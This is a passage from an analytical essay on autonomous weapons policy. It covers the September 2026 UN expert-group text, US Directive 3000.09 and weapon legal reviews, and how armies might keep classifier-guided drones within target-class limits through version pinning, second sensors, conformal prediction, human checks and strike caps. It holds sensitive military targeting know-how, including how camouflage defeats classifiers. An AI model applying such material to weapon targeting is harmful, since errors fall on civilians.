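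The group's chair, In den Bosch, addressed this on September 4, a few hours before the final text was due for adoption. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, he said the group had proceeded on the understanding that a specific group means one that the personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. On his reading, naming a category of targets does not exclude a system from the definition if the system decides which objects within that category to attack.

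Some cases are still unclear. Suppose a reconnaissance crew finds twelve armored vehicles in a forest at dawn, and an official orders drones to attack those twelve. The vehicles seem to be a specific group, but if the drones arrive at noon with only a classifier to find them, they may attack anything in the forest that the classifier labels "armored vehicle", including a truck that drove in at eleven. The official knows more than one who only names a class, but the drones can make the same mistakes. In den Bosch also said that the definition depends on what a system can do, so it may still cover these drones.

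### What survived in September 2026

Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported that the parties agreed on the final elements during the night of September 4. The text was not yet public two days later, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report in The Express Tribune.

Reaching consensus seems to have required considerable deletions. Belgium had warned in March against a "consensus spree" of deletions, according to WILPF, a women's peace organization. At the following week's preparatory meeting for the treaty's review conference, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Switzerland and Panama also regretted omissions. The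 table compares the main clauses of the December draft with what officials have since said about the result.

| Subject in the December 2025 draft | What it controls | What officials said in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on types of target | The words of the order | Not mentioned by Austria, Switzerland, Panama, France or the United States |
| No significant change of mission parameters by the system itself | Whether the limit can shift during a mission | France listed this among the missing elements |
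| Testing, including realistic simulations | The classifier's performance | In den Bosch said users must be able to understand the anticipated effects; France wanted more on tests |
| Legal reviews of new weapons | Either, depending on the reviewer | Türkiye referred to a paragraph on them just before adoption |
| Reviews of significant modifications | Whether performance has changed | France and the United States said this needed more work |

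These statements show that states could agree more easily on a definition and on the need for human judgment than on what should happen when someone changes the software. They don't show whether the clause on types of target was kept.

### The Pentagon's "target groups"

The Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons, in January 2023. The directive distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which are intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

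Autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, while semi-autonomous ones don't. If "armored vehicles on this highway" counted as a specific target group, a program office could call the drone semi-autonomous and avoid that review. The better reading is that an operator who has never located the vehicles hasn't selected them.

American practice shows how easily a weapon can move from one category to the other. A 2025 US paper for the Geneva talks, quoted by Sari, describes missiles that lock onto a target after launch. The operator normally expects the missile to find the target he or she intends to strike. But Sari points out that if the operator widens the search area until the seeker may pick any member of a class, the same missile begins to select targets. This can happen without any change to its software or error rates.

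The 2023 directive also exempts some autonomous weapons from senior review, partly by type of target. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target materiel, such as incoming missiles, and not people. Another covers systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. These exemptions depend on how a weapon's use is described. The missile-defense exemption still makes practical sense because incoming missiles are comparatively easy to recognize, despite Patriot's errors in 2003.

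Elsewhere the directive does deal with performance. It requires realistic testing, and it requires a new senior review of a previously approved weapon if changes to its algorithms, intended target sets or operating environment are substantial enough. In the case of the plated pickups, the engineers could say that the "intended" target was still "armored vehicle", while a tester would report that the drones now attacked a new kind of vehicle. Whether a new review followed would depend on which description reached the officials in charge.

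### Legal reviews of new and changed weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't a party to the protocol but has its own rules for reviewing new weapons.

A legal review of a weapon covers its classifier. Sari shows that military manuals generally define a weapon system to include the components it needs to work as intended, such as sensors and computing equipment. A reviewer can confirm from the brochure alone that radars or tanks are lawful types of target, but needs test results to find out whether the weapon can keep to those types. The tests must cover the terrain and traffic in which the armed forces plan to use it. A classifier could pass a review for use near the front but need a restriction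 against use on highways.

Some weapons would be unlawful even if the order limited them to certain types of target. The ICRC argues that if machine learning lets a weapon change how it functions after activation, users may be unable to predict or explain its behavior, which could make it indiscriminate by nature.

Updates between missions are harder to deal with, because armies may install them often and a full review takes time. The December 2025 draft asked states to review any modification with a significant impact on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. But an update's size doesn't show whether its impact is significant, so someone has to test the new version before deciding whether it needs a review.

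Türkiye said on the record that each state should conduct legal reviews according to its own obligations. A state that is not party to the protocol could therefore endorse the September text without changing its practice.

### States for and against binding rules

The September elements are not binding. The expert group recommended that the treaty's parties endorse them at the Review Conference in November 2026 and decide there, by consensus, how to continue the work.

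By August, more than 70 states, including 66 parties to the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026). At the September meeting, Austria, South Africa, Switzerland and Panama called for negotiations. Switzerland wants a legally binding instrument but would accept some politically binding parts. Austria argued that without common rules, many different national interpretations could undermine the law.

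Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions or prohibitions. It argues that existing law fully applies, that states should choose their own forms of human control, and that these weapons can have significant humanitarian advantages. Türkiye opposes using the group's work as a step toward a binding treaty, and India prefers further deliberation and exchanges of national practice. The United States asked for a multi-year mandate and technical subgroups, without committing to a binding result. France said the next mandate could be a negotiating mandate, but that France would work toward whatever could win consensus.

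Russia is right that the law already requires attackers to verify their targets, and a new treaty that only repeated this would add little to target-class limits. Existing law leaves a gap in how to show that a classifier can do its share of that verification. A useful rule might require test results from conditions like those of the mission, or a comparison of the old and new versions of the classifier before an update reaches the drones. Governments could adopt either requirement nationally without waiting for the talks in Geneva. A treaty would also bind states that wouldn't adopt such a rule on their own, if they joined it.

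## Ways to make the limit depend less on the classifier

### Tying the authorization to one software version

The army could have prevented the dispute over the plated pickups without a new treaty if the general's March order had named the software as well as the target class. A program can compute a short code, called a cryptographic hash, from the classifier's file, and changing even one of the network's numbers produces a different code. If the order contains the code for the version that testers examined and the threshold they used, the drone can compare both with its own and stay disarmed if either differs. The March 10 update would then have disarmed the drones until the general signed a new order.

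The hash shows only that something changed. Comparing how the two versions labeled recent footage of the highway would have revealed the pickups, and the general could then have accepted them or kept the old version.

It is harder to make the authorization lapse automatically when conditions differ from those in which the drone was tested. The drone can compare its position, the date and the time of day with the test conditions, but it can't easily tell whether the enemy has started welding cages to its trucks. Someone at headquarters has to notice that kind of change and withdraw the authorization.

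American policy already contains parts of this measure. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the full text of Directive 3000.09, lists a change in expected enemy countermeasures as a possible reason for a new senior review. It also excludes a general class of targets, or even a particular model of tank, from its definition of a "specific target group", so a drone that selects targets by class can't avoid the review by counting as semi-autonomous. But this review approves a weapon for fielding, and it doesn't cause a commander's order for one highway to lapse when the software changes.

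A presidential memo of June 2026 requires companies to get approval before altering AI models that the military uses, according to *Trump's latest memo puts 'most advanced AI in the world'* (Chen, 2026). This would stop a contractor from adding the pickups on its own, although the official who approves the change may never have heard of the general's order.

Testing has to cover the version that crews will use. In *AGM-88E Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile (AARGM) Program*, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) reports that it withdrew its approval of the Navy's test plan for this anti-radar missile and made the Navy plan new tests, using missiles that included every correction so far.

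The main drawback of retesting is delay. If the enemy changes its paint every two weeks and a retest takes one week, the drones spend half their time either grounded or flying with outdated software. Under Directive 3000.09, engineers should be able to reprogram weapons quickly to correct unintended behavior. There is also pressure to review less. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order on counter-drone systems that bars repeat safety reviews for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. That rule is reasonable for a new mounting bracket, but nobody knows whether retraining a network has changed it materially until someone tests it.

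### Adding a second checker

Version control keeps the classifier from changing unnoticed but doesn't make it more accurate. Adding a second checker can improve accuracy if it makes different mistakes. On the highway where one vehicle in a hundred is armored, a drone using a classifier with a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02 breaches the limit in about 68 percent of its attacks. If designers add a second classifier with the same rates and independent errors, and the drone attacks only when both classify a vehicle as armored, both will recognize an armored vehicle 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 of the time and mislabel another vehicle 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of the time. Breaches then fall to about 4 percent of attacks.

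Now let *r* be the share of the first classifier's false alarms that also fool the second. With the joint hit rate held at 0.9025, the share of attacks that are breaches is

(0.02*r* × 0.99) / (0.9025 × 0.01 + 0.02*r* × 0.99)

| Share of the first classifier's false alarms that fool the second | Other vehicles attacked, per 1,000 examined | Share of attacks that are breaches |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 0.4 | 4% |
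| 10% | 2 | 18% |
| 25% | 5 | 35% |
| 50% | 10 | 52% |
| 100% | 20 | 69% |

The result in the last row is slightly worse than with no second classifier, because the second classifier still rejects some real armored vehicles. To keep breaches below 10 percent of attacks, *r* can't be much above 5 percent.

Two image networks are unlikely to achieve that. In Nagao and Machida's driving simulator, two networks of different designs shared roughly four errors in ten. That figure includes false detections as well as misses, but it suggests that an army's results would be closer to the 50 percent row than to the top one.

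Software engineers hoped for independent errors long before neural networks were common. In N-version programming, separate people write several versions of a program from one specification, and the system uses the majority's output. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a threat. Across a million tests, six programs never failed and the worst failed about 1 percent of the time.

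If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. They actually did so on 1,255, and eight programs failed at once on two of those tests. About half the faults involved more than one program. For instance, several students checked only one of the two angles at which three points form a straight line.

The shared faults Knight and Leveson first analyzed all involved programs from both universities, so the students weren't copying each other. Inexperience doesn't fully explain the results either, because the most experienced real-time programmer's program also had several of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake. They caution that they tested one small application and that the method can still improve reliability, though by less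 than it would if the programs failed independently.

Expense used to limit this method, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions much cheaper to write. However, recent measurements show that the models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was correct 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was correct 90.5 percent of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions.

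*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three leading models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. Choosing a different supplier helps only somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found more agreement between models from the same company, but two models from different companies, with no known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions they both missed. All these results are for text, so they are weak evidence about the value of *r* for vehicles on a road.

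An army can measure *r* for its own pair of classifiers. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't establish the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs, or justify assuming that versions fail independently. However, a drone's second classifier has a much easier standard to meet. If testers collect 59 of the first classifier's false alarms and none fools the second, they can be 95 percent confident that *r* is below about 5 percent. If the first classifier's false-alarm rate is 2 percent, they would need to test it on about 3,000 unarmored vehicles to collect 59 false alarms, and those vehicles would have to resemble the highway's traffic.

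The rule for handling disagreement between checkers matters as much as how good the checkers are. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs control the signals, and the signals turn red if the programs' outputs differ. The equivalent for a drone is to hold fire when its checkers disagree. Under a majority vote among three classifiers, the drone could fire because two similar networks agreed, even if the radar disagreed with them.

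The best second checker is therefore a different kind of sensor, which adds weight, power use and cost to a small drone.

### Holding fire on unfamiliar objects

Designers can also program the drone to hold fire when an object differs too much from the classifier's training examples. Out-of-distribution detection measures this difference as the distance between the object's features and those of the examples. The test by Shin and Kim described earlier is one version. It could stop an attack on an unfamiliar combine harvester, but a caged truck may pass because its features resemble those of caged tanks.

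Conformal prediction comes with a mathematical guarantee. Instead of a single label, it gives a set of labels that probably includes the right one. Designers start with a trained classifier and a separate collection of *n* labeled objects, called the calibration set. For each object, they calculate how badly the classifier did, for example as 1 minus the score it gave to the correct label. They sort these values and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate they will tolerate. Call this value *q*. For a new object *x*, the prediction set *C*(*x*) contains every label whose value is at most *q*. The guarantee is

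P(the true label is in *C*(*x*)) ≥ 1 − α

Suppose there are 999 calibration vehicles and α is 0.05, so *q* is the 950th smallest value. If *q* is 0.7, the set includes every label that scores at least 0.3. A vehicle that scores 0.60 for "armored vehicle" and 0.35 for "truck" gets both labels, so the drone does not attack it. If the scores are 0.90 and 0.06, the set contains only "armored vehicle" and the drone attacks.

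Conformal prediction is easy to add because it works with any trained classifier, as *Spatial-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2024) points out. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) applies it both to an object's class and to the box marking its position in the image.

But the guarantee is an average over all the objects the drone examines, which makes it weak on the highway. If α is 0.05, up to 50 of every 1,000 sets may omit the true label. All 50 could belong to civilian trucks and contain only the label "armored vehicle". The drone would then attack 50 trucks and at most ten armored vehicles, so at least 83 percent of its attacks would breach the limit even though the guarantee held.

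Calibrating on unarmored vehicles alone is better because it bounds the false-alarm rate. Designers need at least 4,999 such vehicles to get a bound of 1 in 5,000, the rate that would bring breaches on the highway down to 2 percent. Even then, the bound holds only on average over the calibration sets they might have collected, so the false-alarm rate with their actual set may exceed it.

All of these guarantees assume that the calibration data and the field data are exchangeable, meaning that the probability of the combined data would be the same in any order. A vehicle on the highway would have to be as typical of the calibration data as any vehicle already in it. This assumption may be reasonable for a factory camera that inspects the same parts every day. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) applies the method to finding runways from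 aircraft, where the weather changes but nobody normally alters the runway to deceive the detector.

In a war, the enemy has reasons to make the field data different. Crews notice which tanks survive and copy their camouflage, and a pattern that fools one network may also fool another. The drones' attacks also change the traffic, because commanders move tanks to another road and send supplies in civilian trucks. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* mentions variants of the method for shifted or deliberately altered data. These variants generally have to assume a limit on the size of the change, but enemy crews don't have to stay within it.

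Abstention also gives the enemy a way to protect its tanks. If drones spare anything unfamiliar, a crew can weld scrap metal to its tank until the tank no longer resembles anything in the training data. An army that values the target-class limit should accept missing some of these tanks, but its commanders will soon be tempted to loosen the test for unfamiliar objects.

### Asking a person to look

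An operator who looks at the image is the most independent check available, because people and networks tend to misjudge different images. Suppose the operator approves 95 percent of the real armored vehicles that the classifier finds and rejects 90 percent of its false alarms. With the highway figures in the table above, breaches then fall from about 68 percent of attacks to 18 percent. If the operator sees only the classifier's label, the share doesn't change.

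The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was close to the second situation, with a symbol on a screen and a minute to act. A better display would show the picture first and reveal the classifier's label only after the operator has said what the picture shows. The army could also mix in pictures of known vehicles to measure how often each operator simply agrees with the label. This only works if the picture has enough detail, since a person may be as unable as a network to identify a truck that is 15 pixels wide.

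The main drawback of having people check the classifier's labels is the time it takes. A drone that examines 1,000 vehicles on the highway labels about 29 of them armored. At 20 seconds each, one operator can check them in ten minutes, but would need about 16 hours to check the results from a hundred such drones.

An operator could instead review a sample of the attacks, such as one in five. They can stop only the false attacks in that sample, so sampling prevents few breaches directly. It is more useful for noticing patterns. After ten false attacks, there is an 89 percent chance that the operator has reviewed at least one, and an operator who sees a caged truck can suspend the mission.

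The drone needs a rule for what to do when jamming cuts its link to the operator. If it holds fire, the enemy can disable it with a jammer. If it attacks anyway, no human checks those attacks. Suppose the link works for 70 percent of targets and the drone attacks the rest without asking. Breaches then make up 44 percent of attacks instead of 18, even though the operator is as careful as before.

Third, the operator can choose the vehicle while the link still works and let the software follow it through the jamming. The software then only has to keep track of one object. But the target has to be in view before the drone loses the link, which rules out searching deep inside a jammed area.

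Official US thinking seems to be moving toward less human confirmation. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes revised targeting doctrine that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Monitoring is a much weaker check than confirmation if the person monitoring has only a few seconds to notice a problem.

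### Capping the harm from a wrong label

Limits on area, time and the number of strikes still work when every recognition measure has failed. If the general sends ten single-use drones to the highway, there can be at most ten breaches, and at a 68 percent breach rate we would expect about seven. With three drones, there can be at most three, and we would expect about two. The expected number of armored vehicles hit falls in the same proportion, from about three to about one.

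An area limit can also make a weapon usable where it would otherwise be too dangerous. According to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, the older American HARM anti-radar missile could stray when a radar switched off, so it often could not be used near schools and hospitals during the Kosovo campaign. A later version added satellite navigation, which keeps the missile within a narrow box around the radar's last known position.

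Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to complete an attack within the time and area that commanders intend. If they can't, they must end the attack or get further input from an operator. Jamming can shift the position a weapon gets from satellites, so the weapon should compare that position with an estimate from its own motion sensors and stop if the two disagree. A limit of three strikes doesn't cap the number of deaths, because one of the targets may be a full bus.

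### Identity from outside the weapon

The drone can also use information about an object that comes from other sources and doesn't depend on how the object looks to the classifier. Friend-or-foe equipment lets a friendly vehicle identify itself, tracking systems report where an army's own units are, and a no-strike list gives the coordinates of places such as hospitals and schools.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems work best as vetoes. A valid friendly reply is a strong reason to hold fire, but silence is weak evidence that a target is hostile, as the Tornado's dead transponder showed. It is even weaker evidence on a road full of civilian trucks, which never carry such equipment. A weapon that treats silence as evidence of hostility will rate every civilian vehicle as slightly more likely to be an enemy.

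A no-strike list has a similar gap because it protects buildings but not passing vehicles such as buses. It may also omit a new clinic that opened after the last update. According to NDTV, some targeting experts have suggested automatic checks against public websites such as Google Maps, with anomalies passed to a person. This might help with fixed sites such as the elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, where a strike killed an estimated 120 children.

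Outside sources create new risks. A drone that sends queries reveals its position, and one that carries codes or a list of friendly positions may expose them to whoever finds the wreck. An enemy crew can also park a tank beside a listed hospital, and a strict veto then protects the tank along with the patients. That is usually the right result under the rule of proportionality, but commanders will count it as a loss.

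### Approving an expected number of breaches

Most of these measures change what the weapon does. The last one changes what the official signs. Instead of the words "armored vehicles", the approval form could give the results to expect on the planned road:

| Item | Entry for the highway |
|---|---|
| Vehicles the drones will probably examine | 1,000 |
| Armored vehicles attacked | 9 or 10 |
| Other vehicles attacked | About 20 |
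| Share of attacks that are breaches | 68%, or 51–81% if between 2% and 0.5% of the traffic is armored |
| Known weaknesses | Caged trucks, armored bulldozers |
| Valid for | One software version, one threshold, daylight, no snow |

The first entries in the table come from the base-rate formula and a traffic estimate. An official who would have readily signed a form that said only "armored vehicles" might well refuse to sign one with this table. The official can also ask for the same table at a higher threshold, and so regains part of the decision that the designers made when they set the original threshold.

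The estimate of wrongly attacked vehicles can look more precise than it is. The false-alarm rate may have been measured on different terrain, and a staff that wants approval can choose a favorable traffic estimate. Giving ranges helps, as does having people outside the program supply the figures. The official may also start to treat an estimate of 20 wrongly attacked vehicles as an allowance, but that is a poor reason to withhold the estimate, because the drones would attack the same vehicles without it.

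Checking strikes afterward tests whether the promised breach rate was accurate. Suppose an official approved a mission on the promise that 4 percent of attacks would be breaches, and investigators then examine 50 strikes and find eight breaches. If the promised rate had been correct, the chance of finding that many would have been less than one in a thousand. The army should then suspend the authorization, whatever the cause.

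These checks need pictures from just before impact or people who can reach the wreckage, and both may be unavailable deep behind enemy lines. Strikes that investigators can verify may also differ from those they can't. Armies don't always plan for monitoring, either. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a US Government Accountability Office survey of officials working on ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets. Three of the ten officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The survey was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

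### The radar mission with these measures

The commander who wanted to attack radar emitters in a box twenty kilometers wide for two hours can reasonably combine most of these measures. Much of the equipment already works together in an existing missile. According to NAVAIR's *AARGM*, a US Navy page on the successor to HARM, crews can define zones where the missile may hit and zones it must avoid. The missile also carries a second seeker, a short-range millimeter-wave radar, and broadcasts a message to help assess the impact.

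According to a manufacturer's briefing published by NDIA, an American defense industry association, planners load a target description and the zones before the flight, and the missile detects the emitter while still attached to the aircraft. After launch, it homes in on the signal, searches for the target with its second seeker, and combines both readings with its satellite position. The crew normally knows about the emitter before firing, so finding the target is easier for this missile than for a munition that searches alone.

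For the loitering munition, the commander's order would name particular types of air-defense radar instead of "radar emitters", and would be valid only for one signature library and one software version. Suppose the box contains four radars of those types and six others: an airport radar, two fixed weather radars and three mobile radars whose positions nobody has recorded. Suppose also that the library matches 90 percent of radars of the named types and 20 percent of the others, and that the commander sends enough munitions to attack every radar it matches.

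| Measures in use | Expected correct attacks | Expected breaches | Share of attacks that are breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature library alone | 3.6 | 1.2 | 25% |
| Plus avoidance zones around the three fixed radars | 3.6 | 0.6 | 14% |
| Plus a second sensor that rejects three-quarters of the remaining false alarms | 3.4 | 0.15 | 4% |

In this example, the second sensor correctly accepts 95 percent of target radars. It could be a camera if a millimeter-wave seeker costs too much. Its errors may overlap little with the signal library's, because a civilian radar can transmit pulses like an air-defense radar's without looking like an air-defense vehicle. The munition holds fire when the sensor and the library disagree, or when a signal matches two library entries. It sends a picture before it dives, so a person can stop the attack if the link works, and investigators can check the attack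 later if the picture gets through. By signing, the official accepts about one breach in every seven missions of this kind.

The avoidance zones protect the airport whatever its radar signal looks like, and the time limit and the number of munitions limit the damage if everything else fails. Both sensors would correctly identify an allied battery's radar if it were the same type as the target, so the battery's protection depends on an up-to-date list of allied positions. No such list covers the three unrecorded mobile radars. If the munition can't contact a person, whether it attacks those radars depends entirely on how the library matches their signals and how the second sensor's software classifies their shapes.
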